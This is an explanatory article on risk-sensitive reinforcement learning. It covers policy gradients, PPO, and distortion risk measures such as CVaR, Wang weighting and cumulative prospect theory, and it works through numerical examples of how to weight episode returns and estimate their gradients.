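# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning on the distribution of episode returns, and whether pessimism improves exploration

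## What does maximising the expected return ignore?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Standard training raises the average reward that the agent collects. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces that average with another property of the results, most often one that gives more weight to bad results. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) traces the idea back to Howard and Matheson, who studied an exponential utility in place of the mean in 1972. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) divides the field into methods that make a measure of risk the objective and methods that keep the mean as the objective but add a limit on risk.

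### Policies, episodes and returns

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that outputs a probability for every possible action. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a finished game or a time limit. The return, R, is the total reward of an episode. Many textbooks, including Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that early reward counts for more. When that factor is 1, the return is a plain sum.

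The same policy rarely earns the same return twice. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, name three sources of the spread. The starting conditions can vary, as in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot-navigation tasks from OpenAI in which goals and obstacles sit in new places every episode. The transitions can be random, so that one action in one state leads sometimes here and sometimes there. And the policy draws its own actions at random. The probability of an episode is a product of these parts, where s stands for a state, a for an action and π for the policy:

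p(episode) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Murphy's version has a further factor for random rewards. Training directly changes only the π factors. An agent can remove the spread caused by its own random choice of actions if it stops choosing them at random. It cannot make a slippery floor less slippery, but it can learn to drive where slipping matters less.

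The return CDF (cumulative distribution function), F(r), is the probability that an episode's return is at most r under the current policy. If F(0) = 0.05, one episode in twenty ends with a return of zero or less. F describes the whole distribution of returns, and the mean is a single number computed from it.

### Two policies with the same mean

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route through a corridor or a short cut along the top of a staircase. On the long route, its return is 8 or 12 with equal probability. On the short cut, its return is 15 in 95% of episodes and −85 in the other 5%, when it falls.

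| | Long route | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | about 21.8 |
| F(0), the chance of a return of zero or less | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 8 | −85 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 8 | −35 |

The standard objective is the expected return, J(θ) = E[R]. For the short cut, it is 0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 85 = 10, the same as for the long route. J depends on F only through the mean, so policies with equal means score the same, however different their worst cases. If the return from a successful short cut rises from 15 to 15.1, the mean becomes 10.095 and maximising J selects the short cut, even though it leads to about 500 falls in every 10,000 episodes.

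Maximising the expected return ignores the variability of outcomes, as *R2L* (2025) puts it. This is more exact than the common claim, made for instance in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that policies trained on expected reward ignore rare but catastrophic outcomes. That claim is slightly too strong, because the falls do lower the mean, taking 4.25 points off the short cut's score. But the mean doesn't show that the loss arrives all at once, in a few episodes.

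Maximising the mean is reasonable for some uses, such as when an operator runs millions of low-stakes episodes and adds up the results. A designer who wants to avoid falls can also penalise them more heavily. If a fall gives a return of −200, the short cut's mean drops to 4.25 and the ordinary objective favours the corridor. This works when a single identifiable event causes the loss, but much less well when a very low return builds up from many small pieces of bad luck, because there is no single event to penalise.

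*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy trained on the mean return with one whose objective also penalises the variance. Over 12,000 evaluations, the penalty cut the chance of a mission loss, meaning a negative return, from 12.9% to 7.5% and improved the worst return from −22.6 to −14.8. It also lowered the expected return by about a quarter, mostly by reducing the high returns from successful risky inspections. A variance penalty applies to deviations on both sides of the mean, but it helped the lower tail here because only failed high-risk inspections produced negative returns.

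### The ordinary policy gradient

Training on the mean needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return fastest. Write p(τ) for the probability of an episode τ. Then J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes (an integral, where states or actions are continuous). The return of a given episode does not depend on θ, so only p(τ) needs differentiating. By the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, ∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ), and therefore

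∇J(θ) = E[ R × ∇log p(τ) ].

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain θ, and so, as the derivation in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) makes explicit, their gradients are zero. Only the policy's terms remain. Their sum is the score of the episode,

S = ∇log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … ,

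and the policy gradient is the mean of return times score:

∇J(θ) = E[ R × S ].

An agent can estimate this gradient without a model of its environment. It runs N episodes, multiplies each return by that episode's score and averages the products. This method is called REINFORCE (Williams, 1992). The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many batches, but the estimate from any one batch can differ from the true gradient (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026), and the difference can be large. The randomness of the environment has dropped out of S but still affects R, so a lucky start makes all of an episode's actions more probable, including the poor ones.

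### Baselines and advantages

A simple property of the score makes the noise manageable. The probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1 whatever the value of θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. That gradient is also E[S]. Hence E[S] = 0, and for any constant b

E[ (R − b) × S ] = E[ R × S ] − b × E[S] = E[ R × S ].

The constant b is a baseline, which doesn't change the mean of the estimate but can greatly reduce its variance. Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode, left with probability 0.8 or right with probability 0.2, and its only parameter is the log-odds of left. The score is 0.2 after a left and −0.8 after a right, so its mean is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If left returns 101 and right returns 100, then without a baseline each episode contributes either 20.2 or −80 to the estimate, and the mean is 0.16. With a baseline of 100, each episode contributes either 0.2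 or 0, and the mean is still 0.16.

The argument requires that the baseline not depend on the action the policy drew, a condition that appears in the lemmas of *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It also requires that every episode count equally. If S is multiplied by a factor that depends on the return, the average of the product need not be zero, so a constant baseline is no longer guaranteed to be harmless.

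Practical methods refine the estimate further. An action cannot change earlier rewards, so its share of the score needs only the rewards from that step onwards. The baseline may also depend on the state, and is usually the average return still to come from that state under the current policy. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict this average. Subtracting the baseline gives the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Most implementations estimate the advantage by generalised advantage estimation, a weighted average of short-range and long-range estimates. The short-range estimates rely more on the critic's predictions, which makes them biased but less noisy than the long-range ones, which rely more on observed rewards.

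An episode can have a low return but a positive advantage, or the reverse. Suppose a robot starts an episode surrounded by hazards, where its average return is −40, and it gets −20. Its advantage is positive because it did better than its average from that start, but the episode may still be one of the worst in the batch.

### On-policy learning and PPO

The expectation in the policy gradient is over episodes from the current policy. A method that follows it literally is on-policy. It collects a batch, takes one step and discards the batch because the policy has changed. Off-policy methods reuse older data and correct for the change by weighting the data by the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The correction for a complete episode is the product of these ratios. A hundred steps with a ratio of 1.05 each give a factor of about 131,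 so the exact correction tends to be too noisy to use.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a compromise that takes several gradient steps on each fresh batch and limits how far they can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the per-action ratio ρ and the estimated advantage A, and maximise the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

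where clip holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with A = 2, the term grows until the action is 20% more probable than it was when the agent collected the data, and is flat beyond that point. For an action with A = −2, it stops improving once the probability has fallen by 20%. But if a bad action has become more probable, say ρ = 1.5, the minimum picks the unclipped value of −3 over the clipped −2.4, and the gradient that would undo the mistake survives.

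The limit made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scored the variants on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on one task, a running robot called half-cheetah.

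Schulman and colleagues call PPO's clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it never exceeds the unclipped one. In risk-sensitive learning, by contrast, a pessimistic objective gives low-return episodes more weight than their frequency alone would give them. PPO's clipping acts on single actions without comparing an episode's return with the rest of the batch, so standard PPO still aims to maximise the mean return.

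### Policy entropy

A policy that settles too early on mediocre actions stops producing the experience needed to find better ones. The usual measure of this risk is policy entropy, which is higher when action choices are more spread out. For a discrete set of actions, it is the sum of −π(a | s) log π(a | s) over the actions. With natural logarithms, entropy is about 1.39 for four equally likely actions and about 0.17 if one action is chosen 97% of the time and the other three 1% each. For the Gaussian policies common in robot control, entropy rises with the logarithm of the standard deviation.

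Implementers often add an entropy bonus to the objective, and Schulman and colleagues say its purpose is to ensure enough exploration. The gradient of the entropy in a given state is a policy gradient with −log π(a | s) in place of the reward, so the bonus acts like an extra reward for improbable actions. Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, also treat higher entropy as the sign of exploration. They changed PPO's clipped objective so that, on average, the policy takes smaller steps towards good actions and larger steps away from bad ones, and found both higher entropy and better learning on simulated control tasks.

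Policy entropy is only a proxy for exploration. A robot whose wheels twitch at random has a high-entropy policy but may never leave its corner of the room.

### Risk, exploration and safety

Discussions of risk-sensitive training easily run together three matters that can vary separately.

An attitude to risk is a preference between the return distributions of finished policies, such as the two in the robot example. That preference can be cautious, or it can favour rare, very high returns. Exploration concerns whether the agent, during training, tries enough different actions and reaches enough different states to find out what works. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* makes this distinction for its own method, ReMax, which scores a policy by the best of several sampled actions. The paper describes risk-sensitive methods as mainly encoding a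 preference over returns, and ReMax as a way to encourage exploration, even though ReMax also favours actions with a chance of a very high result.

In their experiments, Markowitz and colleagues define safety in terms of cost, a count of unwanted events such as entering a hazard. Safety Gym logs cost separately from reward. If the reward leaves those events out, a robot can hit someone's ankle on every trip and still have a narrow return distribution. A robot that never leaves its dock causes no unwanted events, but it also learns nothing. In constrained training, the agent maximises reward while keeping its mean cost within a fixed limit. Like the mean return, the mean cost ignores how outcomes are spread across episodes. A limit of 25 allows a policy that causes 25 unwanted events in every episode, and also one that causes 500 in one episode out of twenty and none in the others.

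Markowitz and colleagues claim that a pessimistic training objective can improve the handling of bad outcomes, exploration and safety together. They trained agents on-policy with a PPO-like method that gives low-return episodes moderately more weight, and they report more exploration, higher total reward and lower cost than with equal weights. One would expect these aims to conflict, because the inspection spacecraft had fewer losses but a quarter less expected value, and an agent that tries more unfamiliar actions will presumably enter more hazards.

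## How can an attitude to risk be written as a function of the return distribution?

Falls on the robot's short cut carry 5% of the weight in the expected return, because they make up 5% of the episodes. A designer who cares more about falls can raise that share and leave the returns themselves alone. Markowitz and colleagues do this by passing the return CDF through a weight function w before averaging:

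J = ∫ u(r) d[w(F(r))].

The function u gives the utility of a return r. The weight function w never decreases, and w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, so w(F(r)) is also a CDF. J is the mean of u under this reshaped distribution. If u(r) = r and w(p) = p, J is the ordinary expected return.

An attitude to risk can be expressed through either the utility function u or the weight function w. The exponential utility that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972 changes u and keeps w(p) = p. In 1987, the economist Yaari showed that the attitude can be expressed through w instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this approach to turn a distribution of returns into a single number. With u(r) = r, the result is a distortion risk measure, which is the mean of the return after w has reshaped its CDF. Markowitz and colleagues mostly use measures of this kind.

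An episode's utility u(R) depends only on its own return R, so an agent could receive u(R) as its reward and learn by the ordinary policy gradient. Weighting episodes requires a different gradient estimate, because each episode's weight depends on how its return ranks against the others.

### A batch of four episodes

When returns take discrete values, the integral becomes a sum in which each return is weighted by the increase in w(F) at that return. An example is a batch with returns of 0, 4, 6 and 10, each with probability 0.25, and the weight function w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)².

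| Return r | F(r) | w(F(r)) | Weight | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.7500 | 0.3125 | 1.250 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.1875 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |

The value of the batch is 3, while its mean is 5. Each return's weight depends on its rank in the batch, not its size. A return of 4 gets a weight of 0.3125 here because one episode had a lower return, but in a batch of 4, 6, 10 and 12 it would be the lowest and get 0.4375.

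The value of 3 is also the expected value of the lower return when two episodes are drawn independently from the same distribution. The lower return exceeds r only if both returns do, which has probability (1 − F(r))². Its CDF is therefore 1 − (1 − F(r))², which is the reshaped CDF in the table. For the lowest of k draws, the weight function is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The mirror case, w(p) = p^k, gives the expected highest return of k draws, because the highest is at most r only if all k are, which has probability F(r)^k. With k = 2, the four weights appear in reverse order and the batch has a value of 7. With k = 4, the value is about 8.6. If an episode returns 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the objective of pass@k training for language models.

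### What the slope shows

For a continuous distribution of returns, the objective is also

J = E[ u(R) × w′(F(R)) ],

where w′ is the slope of w. Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, define their measures in this form. A slope of 2 at some rank means that episodes at that rank count double. The slope averages 1 over all ranks, so extra weight in one place has to come from another.

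A concave w expresses a pessimistic risk profile because its slope falls from the worst episodes to the best, while a convex w is optimistic because its slope rises. For example, the slope of w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² is 2(1 − p), which falls linearly from 2 at the worst rank to 1 at the median and 0 at the best. The slope of w(p) = p² is 2p, which rises linearly from 0 to 2.

### CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return of the worst fraction α of episodes. Its weight function is w(p) = min(p/α, 1), which has a slope of 1/α up to rank α and 0 beyond it. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes get ten times their usual weight and the rest get none.

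Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give two equivalent formulas. One is the average of all the quantiles below α, where the quantile at level p is the return that marks off the worst fraction p of episodes. The other is

CVaR = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)⁺] / α },

where (y − R)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below y, or zero if there is none. The maximum lies at the α-quantile, also known as value at risk. On the short cut with α = 0.1, that quantile is 15, because only 5% of episodes end in a fall. The average shortfall below 15 is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the CVaR is 15 − 5/0.1 = −35.

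Value at risk also has a weight function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at p = α. It is a poor guide to disasters because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. On the short cut, it equals 15 at the 10% level and would still equal 15 if the penalty for a fall were a thousand times larger. Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, also object to CVaR, because it treats all outcomes in the tail alike and ignores those outside it. They prefer smooth functions that give weight to every outcome. One of their examples, applied to F, is w(p) = (1 + c)p − cp² with c between 0 and 1, whose slope falls from 1 + c to 1 − c. At c = 0.5, the batch of four is worth 4, halfway between the mean and the lower of two draws.

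### Wang weighting

The pessimistic weighting in the main experiments of Markowitz and colleagues comes from insurance. The actuary Shaun Wang introduced it in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (2000). On the return CDF, it reads

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η),

where Φ is the standard normal CDF and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The formula converts a rank into a number of standard deviations, adds η and converts back. At η = 0.5, the 5% rank, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, moves to 1.145 below. That point has a normal CDF of 0.126, so the worst 5% of episodes receive 12.6% of the weight. Markowitz and colleagues use η = 0.5 as their standard pessimistic profile and η = −0.5 as the optimistic one.

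The slope is exp(−ηz − η²/2), where z = Φ⁻¹(p). At η = 0.5, it is about 2.0 at the 5th percentile, 0.88 at the median and 0.39 at the 95th percentile. It exceeds 1 for the worst 40% of ranks and stays positive everywhere below the very top, so good episodes still have some influence.

Normal returns give the parameter a simple meaning. If R has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then F(r) = Φ((r − μ)/σ), and

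w(F(r)) = Φ((r − μ)/σ + η) = Φ((r − (μ − ησ))/σ).

This is a normal CDF with the same standard deviation and mean μ − ησ, so the Wang objective for normal returns is the mean minus η standard deviations. For other distributions, this rule is only approximate. It gives 3.20 instead of the exact 3.37 for the batch of four, and −0.9 instead of the exact 2.39 for the short cut.

Markowitz and colleagues report both Wang values for policies trained to maximize the mean return. In CarButton2, a Safety Gym task in which a wheeled robot presses a series of buttons, these policies had a mean test return of 11.5, a pessimistic value of 6.4 and an optimistic value of 16.0. The pessimistic value is 5.1 below the mean and the optimistic value is 4.5 above it. These gaps would be equal if the returns were normal, so the difference suggests a somewhat longer tail of low returns.

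The table sets these objectives side by side, with u(r) = r throughout. The last two columns refer to the delivery robot's two routes.

| Objective | w(p) | Slope from worst rank to best | Batch 0, 4, 6, 10 | Long route | Short cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 1 throughout | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower of two | 1 − (1 − p)² | straight line from 2 to 0 | 3 | 9 | 5.25 |
| Wang, η = 0.5 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.5) | very high, then 0.88 at the median, then near 0 | 3.37 | 9.23 | 2.39 |
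| CVaR, α = 0.1 | min(10p, 1) | 10 for the worst tenth, then 0 | 0 | 8 | −35 |
| Higher of two | p² | straight line from 0 to 2 | 7 | 11 | 14.75 |
| Wang, η = −0.5 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.5) | near 0, then 0.88 at the median, then very high | 6.63 | 10.77 | 13.40 |

All three pessimistic objectives pick the long route, and both optimistic ones pick the short cut. Wang weighting is less pessimistic than the lower-of-two objective on the batch of four but more pessimistic on the short cut. The slope of the lower-of-two function never exceeds 2, so an outcome with a 5% probability can get at most 10% of the weight, whereas the slope of the Wang function grows without limit as the rank approaches zero.

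### Cumulative prospect theory

People often overweight rare outcomes at both ends, as when the same person buys insurance and lottery tickets. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built a model of human choice that allows different weighting functions for gains and for losses. It measures both from a reference return r₀ and needs two integrals:

J = ∫ u⁺(r) d[−w⁺(1 − F(r))] − ∫ u⁻(r) d[w⁻(F(r))].

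The first covers returns above r₀ and accumulates weight from the best outcome down, while the second covers returns below r₀ and accumulates weight from the worst outcome up.

Markowitz and colleagues optimised a version in which r₀ is 10, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 x^0.88. A return 10 above the reference adds about 7.6, while one 10 below it subtracts about 17.1. Both weighting functions have the form p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for losses and 0.69 for gains. The worst 5% of episodes get about 13% of the weight if they are losses, and the best 5% get about 11% if they are gains. The slope is high at both ends and low in the middle, so the risk profile is neither pessimistic nor optimistic throughout.

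One can merge the two integrals into the single form by setting w(p) to w⁻(p) below the reference and 1 − w⁺(1 − p) above it. But w switches between them at p = F(r₀), which changes as the policy improves. Cumulative prospect theory is therefore a special case of the general objective only if w may change with the policy.

### The sign trap

Insurance mathematics usually deals with losses, where a large value is bad. It applies a distortion function g to 1 − F, the probability of exceeding a given level. Vijayan and Prashanth define their measure this way:

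ρ(X) = ∫ from −∞ to 0 of [g(1 − F(x)) − 1] dx + ∫ from 0 to ∞ of g(1 − F(x)) dx.

A concave g raises the probability of every high value. When X is a loss, an insurer who prices by ρ is therefore cautious and charges more for a riskier contract. But an agent that maximises ρ when X is a return becomes optimistic, because the same g raises the probability of the good outcomes.

The batch of four shows the reversal when g is the dual-power function, g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)². The probability of exceeding x is 0.75 for x between 0 and 4, 0.5 between 4 and 6, and 0.25 between 6 and 10, and g turns these into 0.9375, 0.75 and 0.4375. The area is 4 × 0.9375 + 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.4375 = 7, the expected value of the higher of two draws, whereas the same formula applied to F gave 3.

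The conversion between the two conventions is

w(p) = 1 − g(1 − p),

which turns a concave g into a convex w. In terms of slopes, w′(p) = g′(1 − p).

Vijayan and Prashanth recommend concave distortion functions for reasons based on risk aversion, then maximise the resulting measure on rewards. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2026), in *Policy Newton Methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, use the same convention and describe their trained policies as risk-seeking, noting that their gradient gives more weight to episodes with higher returns. With the dual-power function, their agent reached a mean return of 114.4 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 103.0 without distortion, while the standard deviation barely changed (21.1 compared with 20.6).

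In the other example, the agent maximised Gini deviation on a grid where the shortest path runs beside a cliff. The distortion function of Gini deviation, t − t², returns to 0 at t = 1, so it doesn't correspond to a weight function. Gini deviation equals the expected higher of two draws minus the mean, which for the batch of four is 7 − 5 = 2, so maximising it directly rewards spread. The agent took the shortest path. Its best episode scored −12 and its worst −123, compared with −16 and −24 for the agent trained on the mean.

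*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses another convention. The agent learns the quantiles of the return, samples quantile levels, shifts them with a function β, and averages the quantiles at the shifted levels. Setting β(τ) = ατ gives CVaR, because it restricts the sample to the lowest fraction α. Since β acts on levels and w acts on the CDF, each is the inverse of the other. Wang's formula with a positive parameter shifts the sample towards high quantiles, so the paper describes its setting of 1.5 as risk-seeking, whereas a positive η in Markowitz and colleagues is pessimistic.

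| Function | Acts on | Pessimistic about returns if | Pessimistic sign of Wang's parameter | Conversion to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | F | concave | positive | none needed |
| g | 1 − F | convex | negative | w(p) = 1 − g(1 − p) |
| β | quantile level | convex | negative | w is the inverse of β |

Wang already noted in the abstract of his 2000 paper that assets and liabilities take opposite signs of the parameter. His later paper, *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, applies the transform to an asset's CDF and takes the mean under the new CDF as the asset's fair value. Markowitz and colleagues use this form for returns.

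### Coherence

Vijayan and Prashanth favour a concave g because it makes the measure coherent. Coherence is a set of four conditions on a measure of loss. Restated for a measure V that scores returns, with higher values better, they are:

- If one policy never returns less than another, V does not score it lower.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to V.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies V by that number.
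- V of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their separate values, so pooling risks never looks worse than holding them apart.

Every distortion risk measure meets the first three conditions. The last holds when w is concave, so CVaR and Wang weighting with a positive η are coherent. Value at risk fails the last condition. Suppose two independent robots each have a 4% chance of returning −100 and otherwise return 0. At the 5% level, the value at risk of each is 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them loses is 7.84%, so the value at risk of their total is −100, and pooling appears to create a risk that neither robot had. CVaR gives −80 for each robot and about −103 for the total, which is better than the sum of the two separate values, −160.

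Convex weight functions aren't coherent for the opposite reason, because they assign more value to returns that are more spread out. Suppose one bet pays 0 or 10 on a coin toss and another pays the reverse on the same toss. The higher-of-two objective values each bet at 7.5, but together they pay 10 for certain, which is 5 less than the sum of their separate values. Cumulative prospect theory isn't coherent either, since its weighting is neither concave nor convex.

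Coherence is a reasonable requirement for a regulator's measure of combined risk, but it is less relevant to whether an agent learns well. The objective of Markowitz and colleagues doesn't require it, and they trained agents on prospect theory and on both optimistic and pessimistic Wang weighting.

### Risk of the whole return and risk at each step

The objectives above are static: they score the return of the whole episode once. To maximise the mean, an agent only has to maximise the average reward still to come, whatever it has already earned. Under most other static risk measures, the best action can depend on past rewards.

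In a two-step game, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and both outcomes lead to the same state. There the agent chooses between a safe reward of 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5, the mean return over the worst half of episodes.

| Policy | Possible returns | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4, 14 | 4 |
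| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 5 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 10 | 4 (half the time), 10, 22 | 4 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 10 | 0, 12, 14 (half the time) | 6 |

The best policy gambles after a bad start and plays safe after a good one. Episodes with a bad start make up the worst half, and only the average return in that half matters, so the gamble's mean of 6 beats the safe 4. After a good start, the gamble could put an episode in the worst half. A policy that sees only the current state has to treat both starts alike, so it can't do better than 5, even if it chooses at random.

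Luo and Delage describe the usual remedy, which is to add the reward collected so far to the state. The agent then receives a single reward at the end of the episode, −(y − R)⁺, where y is a fixed target. In the game, a target of 12 works. After a start of 0, the safe choice falls 8 short and the gamble falls 6 short on average. After a start of 10, the safe choice has no shortfall and the gamble falls 1 short on average. However, a reward given only at the end provides little guidance during an episode. Many methods therefore settle for a policy without this memory, and Luo and Delage cite several with good practical results. Markowitz and colleagues also write their policy as a function of the current state alone.

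An agent with a static objective may also later prefer to depart from its own plan. After a start of 0, an agent that reapplied the same CVaR to the remaining reward would take the safe 4, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes are 0. Coache and Jaimungal call such plans precommitment strategies, which are optimal only when judged from the starting state. The alternative is time-consistency, which requires that if two courses of action give identical results until tomorrow, and one is sure to look at least as good as the other tomorrow, it must also look at least as good today.

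With a time-consistent risk measure, the agent works backwards from the last step. At each step, it replaces the uncertain future with its risk-adjusted value and adds the current reward. In the game, this gives the second step a value of 4 after either start. The possible totals at the first step are then 4 and 14, and the worst half is again 4. An agent trained this way always plays safe and doesn't need to remember past rewards.

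Applying a risk measure step by step can also be far more cautious than the measure's parameter suggests. Suppose each of ten steps independently gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. CVaR at α = 0.5, applied at each step, values the episode at 0, a return that occurs with probability 1 in 1,024. Applied to the whole return, the same measure gives about 3.8.

Some methods learn the distribution of future returns from each state and adjust it for risk only when choosing an action. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, choose the action with the highest weighted average of mean and tail risk. They aim to maximise the mean return while limiting the probability of a very low one, and acknowledge that their rule is not exactly equivalent to this goal. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* also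 adjusts for risk at each action. The paper reports better performance than its standard agent with two risk-averse settings, and equal or worse performance with the risk-seeking one. These results are in the same direction as the claim of Markowitz and colleagues, but they are for an objective that does not rank whole episodes.

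## How is the gradient of such an objective estimated from sampled episodes?

Changing the parameters θ during training changes both the probabilities of episodes and the ranks of their returns. A return of 4 may move from the 50th percentile to the 40th and so carry a different weight. The ordinary policy gradient, the mean of R × S, has no term for this change in rank. The return CDF, F, determines both the probabilities of returns and their ranks, so the derivation starts with the gradient of F.

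### The exact gradient

F(r) is the mean of an indicator, 1{R ≤ r}, which equals 1 for an episode with a return of at most r and 0 for any other. The indicator of a given episode does not depend on θ. The argument that gave ∇E[R] = E[R × S] therefore works with the indicator in place of the return:

∇F(r) = E[ 1{R ≤ r} × S ].

This is the mean of the score over all episodes, counting the score as zero when the return exceeds r. If it is positive for some parameter, raising that parameter makes returns at or below r more likely.

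The next step writes the objective in terms of F. Suppose that all returns lie between −M and M, and that u(r) = r. Integration by parts turns J = ∫ r d[w(F(r))] into

J = M − ∫ w(F(r)) dr,

where the integral runs from −M to M. The batch of 0, 4, 6 and 10 gives a quick check, with limits of 0 and 10. With w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², the area under the reshaped CDF is 4 × 0.4375 + 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.9375 = 7, so J = 10 − 7 = 3, as before.

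M does not depend on θ, so the chain rule gives

∇J = −∫ w′(F(r)) ∇F(r) dr.

Vijayan and Prashanth prove this theorem with g′(1 − F) in place of w′(F), which is the same quantity. An episode with return R adds its score to ∇F(r) at every r from R upwards, so its score enters ∇J with the coefficient −∫ w′(F(r)) dr, taken from R to M. The mean score is zero, so adding the same constant to every episode's coefficient leaves the gradient unchanged. Adding the integral over the whole range gives

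∇J = E[ C(R) × S ], where C(R) = ∫ w′(F(r)) dr from −M to R.

C(R) replaces the return in the ordinary policy gradient. For w(p) = p, the slope of w is 1 everywhere and C(R) is R plus a constant. For other weight functions, C(R) weights each unit of return by the slope at that point, so a unit counts double where the slope is 2 and half where it is 0.5. A utility function would add a factor u′(r) inside the integral.

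The slope w′ is never negative, so C never decreases. Even a very pessimistic objective therefore does not give a better episode a smaller coefficient than a worse one. It enlarges the differences between the coefficients of bad episodes and shrinks the differences between those of good ones.

The delivery robot's short cut has only two outcomes, so the formula is easy to check. If the robot falls with probability p, then J = −85 w(p) + 15 (1 − w(p)) = 15 − 100 w(p), and ∇J = −100 w′(p) ∇p. The integral gives the same gradient because C rises by 100 w′(p) between a return of −85 and one of 15. At p = 0.05, the rise is 100 for the mean, 190 for the lower of two draws, about 201 for Wang weighting with η = 0.5, and 1,000 for CVaR at α = 0.1.

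### The estimate from a batch

An agent does not know F, but it can estimate F(r) by the fraction of a batch with a return of at most r. Vijayan and Prashanth substitute this fraction into the theorem and estimate ∇F(r) from the same episodes. Number the m episodes from worst to best, so that R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ Rₘ. The estimated CDF is flat between neighbouring returns, which reduces the integral to a sum over i from 1 to m − 1:

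∇J ≈ −(1/m) Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × w′(i/m) × (S₁ + … + Sᵢ).

Each term multiplies the gap between two neighbouring returns by the slope at that rank, and lowers the probability of every episode below the gap. The full formula has one more term, for the gap between the best return in the batch and M. It equals −(M − Rₘ) × w′(1) times the average score, which has mean zero, so the term mostly adds noise. It disappears when w′(1) = 0, as in the lower-of-two objective. Pachal and colleagues remove it in every case by setting M to the best return in the batch. Optimistic Wang weighting needs some such fix, because w′(1) is infinite.

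Pachal and colleagues also regroup the sum so that each episode's score appears only once, which avoids recomputing gradients. The score's coefficient is minus the sum of the weighted gaps above that episode. For the batch of four with w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², the slope is 2(1 − p) and the coefficients are as follows.

| Return | Gap to the next return | Slope at this rank | Weighted gap | Coefficient | Centred coefficient | Centred coefficient for the mean |
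|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | −10 | −6 | −5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | none | 0 | none | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Centring subtracts the average coefficient, −4, from each entry. This works like a baseline, but a batch average is not quite constant, which adds a small error of order 1/m. The pessimistic objective discourages the worst episode more strongly than the mean does and encourages the best one less, though it still encourages the best episode more than any other.

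Wang weighting with η = 0.5 is milder, with centred coefficients of about −5.2, −0.3, 1.5 and 4.0. The optimistic function w(p) = p² gives −4, −2, 0 and 6, the mirror image of the pessimistic row.

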